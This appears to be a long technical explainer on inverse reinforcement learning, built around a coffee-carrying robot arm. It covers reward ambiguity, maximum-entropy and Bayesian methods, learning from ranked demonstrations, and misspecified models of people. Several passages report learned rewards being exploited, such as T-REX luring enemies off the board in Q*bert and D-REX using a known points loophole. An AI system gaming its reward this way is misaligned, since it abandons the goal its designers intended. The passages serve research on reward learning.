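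For example, suppose the arm gains 5 points when the cup enters the space above the laptop and loses 5 when it leaves. Ignoring discounting, every route across the desk keeps its old score. But someone who read the reward function and noticed only the 5 points for entering would think the person wanted the cup above her laptop.

In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping and positive rescaling preserve the best policy whatever the robot's actions do. Any other change may lead to worse behaviour in some environment. In a particular environment, many other changes may be harmless, such as any change to the laptop penalty at the original desk that keeps it above 0.5.

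### The same desk and a different one

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. A robot at the original desk doesn't need to know whether the laptop penalty is 2 or 20. But it would need to know at a new desk with a direct route of length 1.0 over a laptop and a detour of length 4.0. With a penalty of 2, the direct route scores $-3.0$ and the detour $-4.0$, so the direct route is better. With a penalty of 20, the direct route scores $-21.0$, so the detour is better.

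Skalse and colleagues proved that, if the environment stays the same, perfect knowledge of an expert's optimal behaviour is enough to compute an optimal policy. The proof assumes that the expert sometimes takes each of the equally good actions. This assumption rules out the zero reward, because under that reward she would sometimes carry the cup straight over the laptop. A single recording isn't enough to rule it out, because it may not show every action she sometimes takes.

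People don't always choose the best action, and their lapses provide information about the strength of their preferences. Someone who avoids the laptop on 95 trips out of 100 probably minds it less than someone who never once crosses it. Cao and colleagues studied a mathematical version of such a person, who takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. Even if an observer knew exactly how often she took each one, the observer could choose any numbers $v(s)$ at all and find a reward that fits:

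$$f(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is how often she takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $\lambda$ is how random her choices are, and $\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$. $v(s)$ stands for everything she can expect from $s$ onwards. We can't tell from her behaviour how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much comes from where it leads.

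Counting the unknowns gives the same result. Ten situations with four actions each give 40 rewards to find. The action frequencies in each situation add up to 1, so her behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, leaving ten free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to much more general sets of situations and actions, including continuous ones. In a fixed environment, behaviour still determines the reward only up to shaping and changes in cases that never arise.

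This ambiguity can cause a serious error when the learned reward is used on a different robot. Suppose a person values a lifted cup at $+1$ and a dropped one at $-9$, and that a quick grab drops the cup 10% of the time. The average value of a quick grab is $0.9-0.9=0$. Someone with the opposite tastes, who values a lift at $-1$ and a drop at $+9$, also gets an average of 0, so the two people would choose quick grabs equally often. If the new robot's gripper drops half the cups it grabs quickly, the average under the first person's values is $-4$. But a robot that has inferred the opposite tastes will calculate $+4$ and grab quickly to drop cups.

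Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Whenever the odds of an action's outcomes change, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can give that action any average value in the new one. The result holds only if the reward can vary with the action's outcome. If the designer lets the reward depend only on the situation and the action, this freedom disappears, but the free numbers in Cao and colleagues' formula remain.

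Observing the same person in a second environment can remove the remaining ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that if her actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, or if she discounts the future differently in each, then at most one reward fits both sets of behaviour, apart from a constant added everywhere. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping: the method fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can change the reward in the same way. Environments that barely differ are also of little practical use, because small errors in the estimated frequencies then cause large errors in the reward.

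### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

Abbeel and Ng's feature matching has an ambiguity of its own, because many blends of policies can have the same average totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them with a principle from statistics: pick the probabilities that match the data and are otherwise spread as evenly as possible. Entropy measures this evenness. If $f_\zeta$ lists the feature totals of trajectory $\zeta$, and $\tilde f$ the demonstrators' average totals, the problem is to maximise

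$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\ln P(\zeta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta=\tilde f,\qquad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)=1.$$

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, $\theta$ for the features and $c$ for the total probability, and sets the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero. This gives $-\ln P(\zeta)-1+\theta\cdot f_\zeta+c=0$, or

$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

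where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers $\theta$ act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The formula is exact when actions have certain outcomes, and Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation when they don't.

To find the weights, the algorithm compares the model's average feature totals with the demonstrators'. If the model predicts more left turns than people make, the algorithm lowers the weight on left turns, and it repeats such adjustments until the totals match. Because the totals match, the result keeps Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee, but it is a single, partly random policy. The scale of the reward also matters, because doubling all the weights leaves the best route unchanged but makes the model predict that a person will take it more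 consistently.

An alternative is to apply the exponential rule to each action separately. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road before they split. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the rule at each junction gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, because it splits the probability evenly between the two roads at the first junction, regardless of how many routes follow each one. On the way back from B to A, this second model would give the same routes different probabilities.

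Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over twelve weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and 7,403 for testing. The map had over 300,000 road segments. They described each route with 22 features, based on its mileage on different types of road and its number of turns of each kind.

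The test gave each model the start and end of a trip and asked for the driver's route.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction-by-junction model, using its lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

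The maximum-entropy model significantly outperformed the others, but it beat the next best by only about one percentage point. Assuming that drivers took the fastest route, which requires no knowledge of their preferences, correctly predicted 72% of the distance. None of the 22 features described the traffic at the time, so the model could not represent a driver's decision to avoid a jam. Its weights were also an average over all the drivers.

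Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a driver's trade-offs between kinds of road and turn do not depend on the destination, so trips to different destinations showed the same preferences applied to different problems. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), they used the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn, and even the destination, from the first part of a trip. All of these tests measured prediction, and a model can predict routes well even if it is wrong about why drivers chose them. Hwang and colleagues still use the 2008 formula to train their robot's reward function.

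### Keeping a probability for each goal

Maximum-entropy inference usually produces one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical set of demonstrations contains too little information for a single answer, and that the robot should keep a probability for every candidate reward. It starts with a prior, the probabilities before any demonstration, and updates them by Bayes' rule:

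$$P(R\mid O)\;\propto\;P(R)\,\exp\Bigl(\alpha\sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)\Bigr)\Big/\prod_i Z_i(R).$$

Here $O$ is the set of recorded situations and actions, and $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the highest total reward the person could still get under $R$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Each $Z_i(R)$ makes the probabilities of the possible actions in situation $s_i$ add up to 1. The rationality parameter $\alpha$ measures how reliably the person is assumed to choose what she prefers. If $\alpha$ is zero, she picks at random.

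The coffee task needs only two candidates and one choice, between the direct route of length 1.0 over the laptop and the detour of length 1.5. Under goal A, the score is minus the length. Under goal B, a pass over the laptop costs another 2 points. With a rationality parameter of 2, the probabilities of the detour are

$$P(\text{detour}\mid A)=\frac{e^{2(-1.5)}}{e^{2(-1.5)}+e^{2(-1.0)}}\approx 0.27,\qquad P(\text{detour}\mid B)=\frac{e^{2(-1.5)}}{e^{2(-1.5)}+e^{2(-3.0)}}\approx 0.95.$$

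If the robot starts with equal priors, then after it sees one detour the probability that she cares about the laptop is

$$P(B\mid\text{detour})=\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.27}\approx 0.78.$$

A second detour raises it to 0.93.

These figures depend on both the rationality parameter and the starting probability of B. With a rationality parameter of 10, a single detour would raise the probability of B to 0.99, while with a parameter of zero the probability would stay at 0.5 however many detours she took. With a starting probability of 0.1, two detours would raise it only to 0.58.

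Repeating the demonstration is a poor way to find out how much she cares about avoiding the laptop. Under another possible goal, C, the penalty for passing over the laptop is 20 points. Goals B and C both predict the detour, and the only difference is that she would cross the laptop about once in 21 trips under B and practically never under C. If B and C started out equally likely, she would have to take 48 detours in a row before C was ten times as probable as B.

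Real tasks have too many candidate rewards to list. Ramachandran and Amir's program therefore takes a random walk through them, spending more time at the more probable ones. It uses the rewards it visits as a sample. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 situations and simulated experts, its estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less reward.

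### What narrows the candidates

Changing the desk layout is more informative than repeating the demonstration. If the person accepts a detour that adds 1 unit of length but goes over the laptop when the detour adds 3, then her penalty for passing over the laptop is between 1 and 3 units of length, assuming she always takes the route she prefers. Testing a detour that adds 2 would halve that range.

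Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) turned this idea into a theorem in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the reward into a known part that belongs to the task, such as getting the car parked, and a part that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers, which the robot must learn. In their setup, the person can remain in a situation or move to a reference situation with a reward of zero, and the robot adds a known bonus or penalty for remaining. Her choice shows whether her own reward for the situation is larger or smaller than the amount that would cancel the bonus or penalty.

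Each demonstration covers every situation and halves the possible range of each reward. If rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many situations there are. This assumes that the person never makes a mistake and that the robot can set any task. A household robot can't rebuild the kitchen for each demonstration or offer its owner bonuses in units of her own reward. But a team that collects demonstrations can move the laptop to vary what the person has to give up to avoid it. This will teach the robot more than another hundred copies of one detour.

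Prior knowledge can also help choose among rewards that fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one kind of prior for tasks in which most situations carry almost no reward, and another for tasks with a few valuable goals. For adventure games, they use a prior in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm finds the most probable reward under the first of these priors when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, so its preference for small rewards is equivalent to a belief that rewards are rare.

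For the coffee arm, a designer who knows that spilled coffee can damage keyboards might give goal B a starting probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. This protects laptops before anyone has given a demonstration. If the owner doesn't mind the risk, a single direct pass from her lowers the probability of B to 0.37, because such a pass is very unlikely under goal B. But until it sees her make a direct pass, the robot will follow the designer's opinion and take the detour.

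The person can also say what matters. Hwang and colleagues' method, Masked IRL, combines demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". Their robot arm delivers a mug, and 19 numbers describe the situation: the position and rotation of the arm's hand, and the positions of the laptop, the table and a person. A large language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. In training, the algorithm changes an irrelevant number at random and penalises the reward function if its output changes:

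$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}\bigl(1-m^{(j)}\bigr)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\,\bigr|.$$

Here $m^{(j)}$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if not, $s^{(j)}$ is the situation with that number changed, and $r(s\mid\ell)$ is the reward given instruction $\ell$. The algorithm adds this penalty to the usual maximum-entropy loss, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistaken mark. Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked badly when the language model made the marks, probably because deleting them sometimes removed information the robot needed.

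An instruction can be ambiguous too. If the person only says "Stay away", a second language model compares her demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what she meant. If her path bends around the laptop, the model completes the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop".

In simulation, the researchers defined preferences by five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. A preference could favour more of a feature, favour less of it, or ignore it, which gives 242 combinations, excluding the one that ignores all five. The main measure was how often the learned reward identified the better of two trajectories. A method that used the same instructions without the masks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

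Two experts guided a real robot arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers then used the learned rewards to choose among recorded trajectories, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best one. Compared with the method without masks, the average shortfall was 44.8% smaller with the language model's masks and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks.

When instructions were ambiguous, the language model's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. This test covered only six preferences, each about a single object, and the researchers made the ambiguous instructions by removing words from clear ones. The experts in the real-arm test also demonstrated preferences the researchers had assigned to them. The results show that language can remove a good deal of ambiguity when the instruction is true and the 19 numbers already describe the relevant object.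 An owner worried about an open sketchbook could say so, but the numbers don't include its position.

### Acting before the goal is certain

A robot with several candidate goals still has to choose a policy, or way of acting. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the best average result is the one that is optimal for the probability-weighted average of the candidate rewards. This works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging its value over the candidate rewards gives the same result as computing its value under the average reward.

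Suppose the detour at a new desk adds 1.7 to the length. After one demonstration, goals A and B have probabilities of 0.22 and 0.78, so the average penalty for crossing the laptop is $0.78\times2=1.56$, and the robot goes straight over. After two demonstrations, the average penalty is about 1.85, and the robot takes the detour.

Averaging requires goals to share a scale, as goals A and B do because both deduct one point per unit of length. Multiplying every number in goal B by ten would leave its best routes unchanged but give it ten times the influence on the average. Averaging can also make opposite goals cancel out. If a robot assigns equal probability to a person wanting its arm close to her and wanting it far away, the average reward does not depend on her position, which is wrong in both cases.

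A more cautious robot finds each route's worst score under any candidate goal, then chooses the route whose worst score is highest. At the new desk, the detour scores $-2.7$ under both goals, while the direct route scores $-1.0$ under A and $-3.0$ under B. The robot therefore takes the detour, even before it sees the first demonstration.

The cautious rule ignores how likely each goal is. If the designer adds goal C with a probability of one in a thousand, the robot will accept a detour almost 20 units longer to avoid the laptop, even though adding C raises the average penalty by only about 0.02. Caution makes sense when a mistake can't be undone, but it makes the robot's behaviour depend on the most extreme goal the designer thought to include.

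A robot can also act on its best estimate and let the person correct it. In the second part of their paper, Amin, Jiang and Singh assume that the tasks arrive in any order, even the least helpful one. The robot plans with the reward at the centre of the region of remaining candidates. If its plan is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best possible, the person demonstrates what she would have done, and the algorithm discards the candidates that are inconsistent with her demonstration. The number of such mistakes grows at most in proportion to $d^2\ln(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of features. With fifteen features, the proof guarantees only that each mistake shrinks the region by about 3%, so progress may be slow. The robot may never learn the exact reward, for example if it always gets the same task, but in that case repeating the person's demonstration is enough.

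This procedure learns what the person wants by making mistakes, which is a bad method when a mistake could spill coffee on a keyboard. The robot could instead ask before moving. With one demonstration and a detour that adds 1.7 points, its best guess is to go over the laptop. There is a 78% chance that the detour would be better by 0.3 points, so a reliable answer would improve the result by 0.23 points on average, and asking is worthwhile if the question bothers her less than that. At the original desk, asking whether the penalty for passing over the laptop is 2 points or 20 would not help, because the robot would take the detour either way.

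## When the demonstration or the model of the person is wrong

The coffee calculations so far have assumed that the person moved the cup along the route she intended, that she wanted the robot to do as she did, that the designer had listed everything she cared about, and that she chose between routes by a known formula. None of these assumptions holds for real people. More recordings correct some of the resulting errors and make others worse.

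### The flight the pilot meant to fly

An expert can know what a good performance looks like and still be unable to produce one. Researchers at Stanford had this problem when they taught a radio-controlled helicopter to do aerobatics. Their pilot drifted out of position during repeated flips, and his speed varied from one attempt to the next. Specifying the flight path by hand was no easier, because it had to be one the helicopter could physically fly.

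Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, treated each attempt as a distorted copy of a single flight that the pilot had in mind. Averaging the attempts second by second would not recover that flight. Twelve seconds in, the helicopter might be upside down in one attempt and already upright in another, and the average of the two may be impossible to fly. They modelled the intended flight and the recordings together:

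$$z_{t+1}=f(z_t)+b_t+\text{noise},\qquad y_j^k=z_{\tau(k,j)}+\delta_j^k+\text{noise}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the helicopter's state and the pilot's controls at moment $t$ of the intended flight. In the first equation, which makes that flight obey the physics, $f$ is a crude model of how the helicopter moves, and $b_t$ is a slowly changing correction for errors the model makes in every attempt. In the second equation, $y_j^k$ is step $j$ of attempt $k$, $\tau(k,j)$ is the matching moment of the intended flight, and $\delta_j^k$ is the pilot's slow drift out of position.

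The algorithm starts with a guess at the intended flight and lines up each attempt with it, using a technique that speech researchers developed for words spoken at different speeds. It then re-estimates the flight and the sizes of the errors from the aligned attempts, and repeats both steps. The researchers also added advice of the kind an instructor gives a novice, such as that the helicopter should stay in one place during a flip and that a loop should lie in a vertical plane. The algorithm treats this advice as another noisy measurement, because nobody can keep a helicopter exactly in place during a flip.

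In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng describe how the pilot flew for 20 minutes to provide data for the crude model, then demonstrated each manoeuvre about ten times. The team kept the five or so reasonably good attempts and aligned them. They also used the aligned attempts to build a more accurate model of the helicopter for each moment of the manoeuvre, because the crude model's error in vertical acceleration had reached three times gravitational acceleration in some manoeuvres.

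The "tic-toc" was a harder test than flips or rolls. In this manoeuvre, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and pitches quickly back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The team's repeated attempts to fly it along a handwritten path had all failed, but the helicopter flew it on the first attempt with the inferred path. During rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for an earlier controller that followed a handwritten path. In its first complete airshow, it strayed an average of 3.29 metres from the target path, and using data from its own flights then reduced this to 1.75 metres.

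Those last figures measure how closely the helicopter followed the inferred flight, which could in principle be the wrong flight. The pilot's opinion is better evidence of whether it was the right one, and he agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. The inferred loops were also rounder than any he had flown, although nobody had told the algorithm that loops should be round.

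The method works when the pilot's errors differ from one attempt to the next, as they did here. If five attempts each have an independent error of one metre, the error in their average is about 0.45 metres. But if the pilot flies one metre too far north every time, the average is also one metre too far north. Only outside knowledge can remove a shared error, and in this project that knowledge came from the advice and from the people who chose which attempts to keep. The method also assumes that every demonstrator intended the same thing. If five operators carried a cup to the left of a laptop and five carried it to the right, the method would look for one route that all ten had meant to take.

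### Learning from worse and better attempts

Some demonstrators never come close to what they intend, so there is no good flight hidden among their attempts. They may still be able to tell which attempts were better. In 2019 Brown, Goo and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns from such a ranking. It trains a neural network to give each situation a reward, so that better attempts earn higher totals. If $\hat J(\tau)$ is the total for attempt $\tau$, the model's probability that attempt $j$ is the better of two is

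$$P(\tau_j\succ\tau_i)=\frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}},$$

and training raises this probability for every pair in the ranking. A reinforcement learning program then looks for behaviour with the highest total reward, which may be better than anything in the recordings. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so it tends to reproduce their faults.

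Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Atari video games. For each game, they took twelve demonstrations from a program at different stages of learning to play and ranked them by their real scores. They hid the score from the reward network.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
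| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and failed completely in the eighth, although these scores come from the best of three training runs. Some of the successes were odd. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for longer games, whether or not they led to a win. In Q*bert, the program scored by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The learned rewards for Q*bert also matched the real scores poorly.

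When paid online workers ranked the same demonstrations from video, their rankings agreed with the real scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. A further test used demonstrations from novice human players, ranked by their real scores, and T-REX beat the best of them in three of five games.

A reward learned from a ranking can also favour a route that nobody ranked. Suppose a person carries coffee around her laptop by routes of length 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5, and prefers the shorter ones. A reward that penalises length fits her ranking perfectly, but the best route under that reward is the direct one, of length 1.0, which goes over the laptop. To prevent this, somebody has to include a trip over the laptop in the ranking and place it below the detours.

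Later the same year, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, by Brown, Goo and Niekum, removed the need for a person to rank the demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator's behaviour, then runs the cloned policy with more and more random actions mixed in. It assumes that more randomness means worse performance, ranks the runs accordingly, and passes the ranking to T-REX. It beat the best demonstration on eight of nine simulated tasks, again counting the best of three runs. On Q*bert it did so through a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

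Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which a robot is sure to outdo its demonstrator. Let $J^*$ be the best possible result and $J_D$ the average result of the demonstrations, both by the true reward. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ the largest difference between the robot's feature expectations and those of the best policy. The robot does better than the demonstrator if

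$$J^*-J_D>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a learned reward that is off by at most 0.001, the last term is 0.2. The demonstrator's shortfall must therefore exceed 0.2 even if the robot pursues the learned reward perfectly. This condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse, but the robot also has to learn an accurate reward from her poor demonstrations.

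D-REX makes that harder in one respect, because random actions disrupt habits as well as good choices. If an operator always waits before moving, as Cowling's did, the cloned policy does too, and random movements cut the wait short. The ranking then treats waiting as a sign of quality.

### From rankings to progress

Since 2025, much of the work on faulty demonstrations has shifted from judging whole attempts to judging moments within them. A progress model is a neural network that estimates, from observations of a robot, how much of the task it has completed, so the robot can get feedback before the attempt ends. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models and finds that the field still lacks a shared framework for defining and testing them.

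The simplest training label for progress is elapsed time. Eight seconds into a sixteen-second demonstration, the label is 50%. This label rises even while the demonstrator is fumbling, so, as *Event2Reward* (2026) points out, a model trained on it may reward a robot for undoing its progress. *Event2Reward* instead uses records of real robots with stalls, setbacks and recoveries marked. Marking a setback only requires recognizing that a robot with a jammed plug has slipped back, not deciding whether it is 40% or 45% finished. After 30 minutes of training with the resulting rewards, real robots succeeded in 60.0% of attempts at three precise insertion tasks, compared with 23.3% when they were rewarded only for finishing.

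Even good demonstrations contain wasted steps, so discarding whole demonstrations doesn't solve the problem. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) looks for these steps by comparing many demonstrations of the same task, much as the helicopter work compared flights. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) treats the demonstrator's retries as evidence that something has just gone wrong, and gives those stretches of the demonstration less weight in behaviour cloning.

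*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies ranking to more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Its model learns to measure progress from good demonstrations and to pick the better of two videos. Software labels these comparisons using three rules: a successful attempt ranks above a failed one, a video of the requested task above a video of another task, and a video played forwards above one with part of the action reversed. The model receives only eight frames of each video, so it cannot use length as a sign of quality. In the team's own experiments, robots that learned with the model's help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best competing method.

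All these methods define a fault as something that delays or prevents completion. Liang and colleagues rank attempts at the same task by how much of it the robot completed, so nothing in their procedure ranks a delivery that goes around the laptop above one that goes over it. The methods can repair clumsy demonstrations on a large scale, but only relative to a goal someone has already chosen.

### Whether people want a robot to act as they do

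A demonstration can be skilful and typical of the person but still be the wrong thing to copy. Someone may carry coffee over her laptop because she can feel the cup tilting, but not want a robot to do the same. Imitation assumes that she wants the robot to act as she does.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with fifteen students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove for 15 to 20 minutes on a 9.6-mile track that included slow traffic, lane changes and junctions. The students later returned as passengers in a simulated autonomous car. For each of four driving tasks, they experienced an aggressive style, a defensive style, another student's style and their own. Nobody told them that one of the styles was theirs. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings, because students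 in a pilot study had recognised their own jerky braking.

After each task, the students rated the styles for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers scored each style's defensiveness using measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through a turn.

Nine of the fifteen students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. On average, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the student's own (p = 0.012). But on each task, between 80% and 93% of the students preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. The defensiveness scores of these two styles, the preferred and the believed closest, had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation between the style they believed was closest and their real style was only 0.40, and between 46% and 67% of the students failed to identify their own driving.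 When the car reproduced one student's own lane change, she complained that it left more room than she would have.

The study had only fifteen participants, and twelve were under 25. The statistical test pooled about sixty ratings from the fifteen, which makes the result look firmer than it is. When the researchers analysed the four tasks separately, the difference was significant for only two. The simulator did not move, so the students couldn't feel the acceleration. They also chose from four styles, so the study shows which of these they liked best, not how they would ideally like to travel.

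Later work supports the weaker conclusion that many people do not want a car to copy their own driving. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of how cars position themselves within a lane, found that only some participants preferred a style like their own. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic. The paper's discussion adds that people may accept more aggressive driving as they come to trust the technology. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as inconclusive.

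Schwager and colleagues' system learns from what drivers do while the car is driving itself. When a driver presses a pedal to change the car's speed, the system adjusts the speed it will use at that spot next time. It starts the change earlier than the driver did, to allow for the driver's reaction time, and goes only halfway to the driver's speed, because drivers tend to overreact. In a simulator study with 43 regular users of driver assistance, satisfaction rose significantly and drivers intervened significantly less often.

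This fault can occur even when Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of matching the expert holds. A robot can match a driver on every feature, and so score as well as she does by the standard she uses when driving, but still disappoint her as a passenger because she then uses a different standard. More recordings of her driving would only help the robot estimate the first standard more precisely.

### A feature missing from the list

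The coffee calculation in the previous section worked because the robot could consider a penalty for passing over the laptop. Suppose instead that it measures only the length of the route and has two candidate goals: "shorter is better", which takes away a point per unit of length, and "longer is better", which adds one. With the same routes and a rationality parameter of 2, the detour again has a probability of 0.27 under "shorter is better". Under "longer is better", its probability is

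$$ P(\text{detour}\mid\text{longer})=\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{2}}\approx0.73.$$

If the two goals start out equally likely, two detours raise the probability of "longer is better" from 0.50 to 0.88, and five raise it to 0.99. Each time the person repeats the same sensible precaution, the robot becomes more certain of the wrong goal, which would lead it to take the longest route it could find even when the desk is empty.

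Keeping a probability for each goal does not help when the right goal is not among them. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed that the robot should also ask whether any of its goals explains the person well. Their method infers the rationality parameter together with the goal:

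$$P(\theta,\alpha\mid\xi)\;\propto\;P(\xi\mid\theta,\alpha)\,P(\theta,\alpha),$$

where $\xi$ is the demonstration, $\theta$ the goal and $\alpha$ the rationality parameter. If every goal makes the demonstration look like a poor choice, the most likely value of $\alpha$ falls. Bobu and colleagues read a low value as a warning about the robot's list of goals, and have the robot learn less from the demonstration. They tested the method on a robot arm, with full demonstrations and with pushes during a task.

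Suppose the designer fixes the goal as "shorter is better" and lets the rationality parameter be 0 or 2 with equal probability. A value of 0 means that the person picks at random and takes the detour half the time. After two detours, the probability of that value is

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.27^2}\approx0.78.$$

The robot now has reason to think that it cannot explain what she is doing. It doesn't conclude that she enjoys long routes.

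That protection works only if the designer has ruled out "longer is better" as a goal. If all four combinations of the two goals and two parameter values start out equally likely, then after two detours the probability is 0.48 that she deliberately seeks long routes and 0.45 that she chooses at random. After ten detours, the probability that she seeks long routes is 0.96. The warning appears only when no goal on the list fits, so a wrong goal that happens to fit will prevent it, and there are more such goals when the designer includes more features.

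A low value is also ambiguous, because the person may have a reason the robot cannot represent, or she may be bad at guiding the arm. Repetition can help separate the two, since a clumsy person will miss in all directions, while someone protecting a laptop will bend the route at the same place each time. But the parameter is a single number and does not record where she deviated.

A robot that correctly infers that its list of features is incomplete avoids learning something false, but it still plans the shortest route, which goes over the laptop. To do better, it needs a new feature, and the surest way to get one is to ask the person.

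### Goals and biases in the same behaviour

The rationality parameter allows for random lapses, but people also make systematic mistakes, such as putting off unpleasant jobs, ignoring small risks and sticking to old routines. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a robot cannot infer both a person's biases and her goals from her behaviour alone.

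They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which is the way she turns wants into actions, with all her biases. Together these produce her policy, so $p(R)=\pi$. An observer sees only $\pi$, and many pairs produce it:

| What she might want | How she might choose | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee kept away from the laptop | Takes the best action | Takes the detour |
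| Coffee carried over the laptop | Takes the worst action | Takes the detour |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | Takes the detour |

In the previous section, the robot could determine a person's reward by watching her in a second environment, but only because it already knew how she chose. If it doesn't know this, a new desk does not help, because someone who wants the opposite and always acts against her own wants will behave just as she does at every desk.

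Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest, and nobody would call the second row of the table simple. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this preference doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, written $K$. A program that describes a planner and a reward can also generate the behaviour, by running one on the other, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself:

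$$K(p,R)\ge K(\pi)-c.$$

A description of everything she does can be turned into a reward and a planner with two short additions: the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. This pair explains her behaviour perfectly and is only slightly longer than the description, so it is close to the simplest pair possible. It also treats all her mistakes as things she wanted to do. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner pick the action with the lowest reward adds hardly any length, and a robot that adopted the reversed reward would work against her.

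The true pair is probably longer, because it specifies which of her actions were mistakes, and her behaviour doesn't contain that information. So a preference for simple explanations favours the empty ones, if anything. The constants in these inequalities depend on the programming language, and a language designed around human psychology could make the true pair short, but its designer would already have built in the answer.

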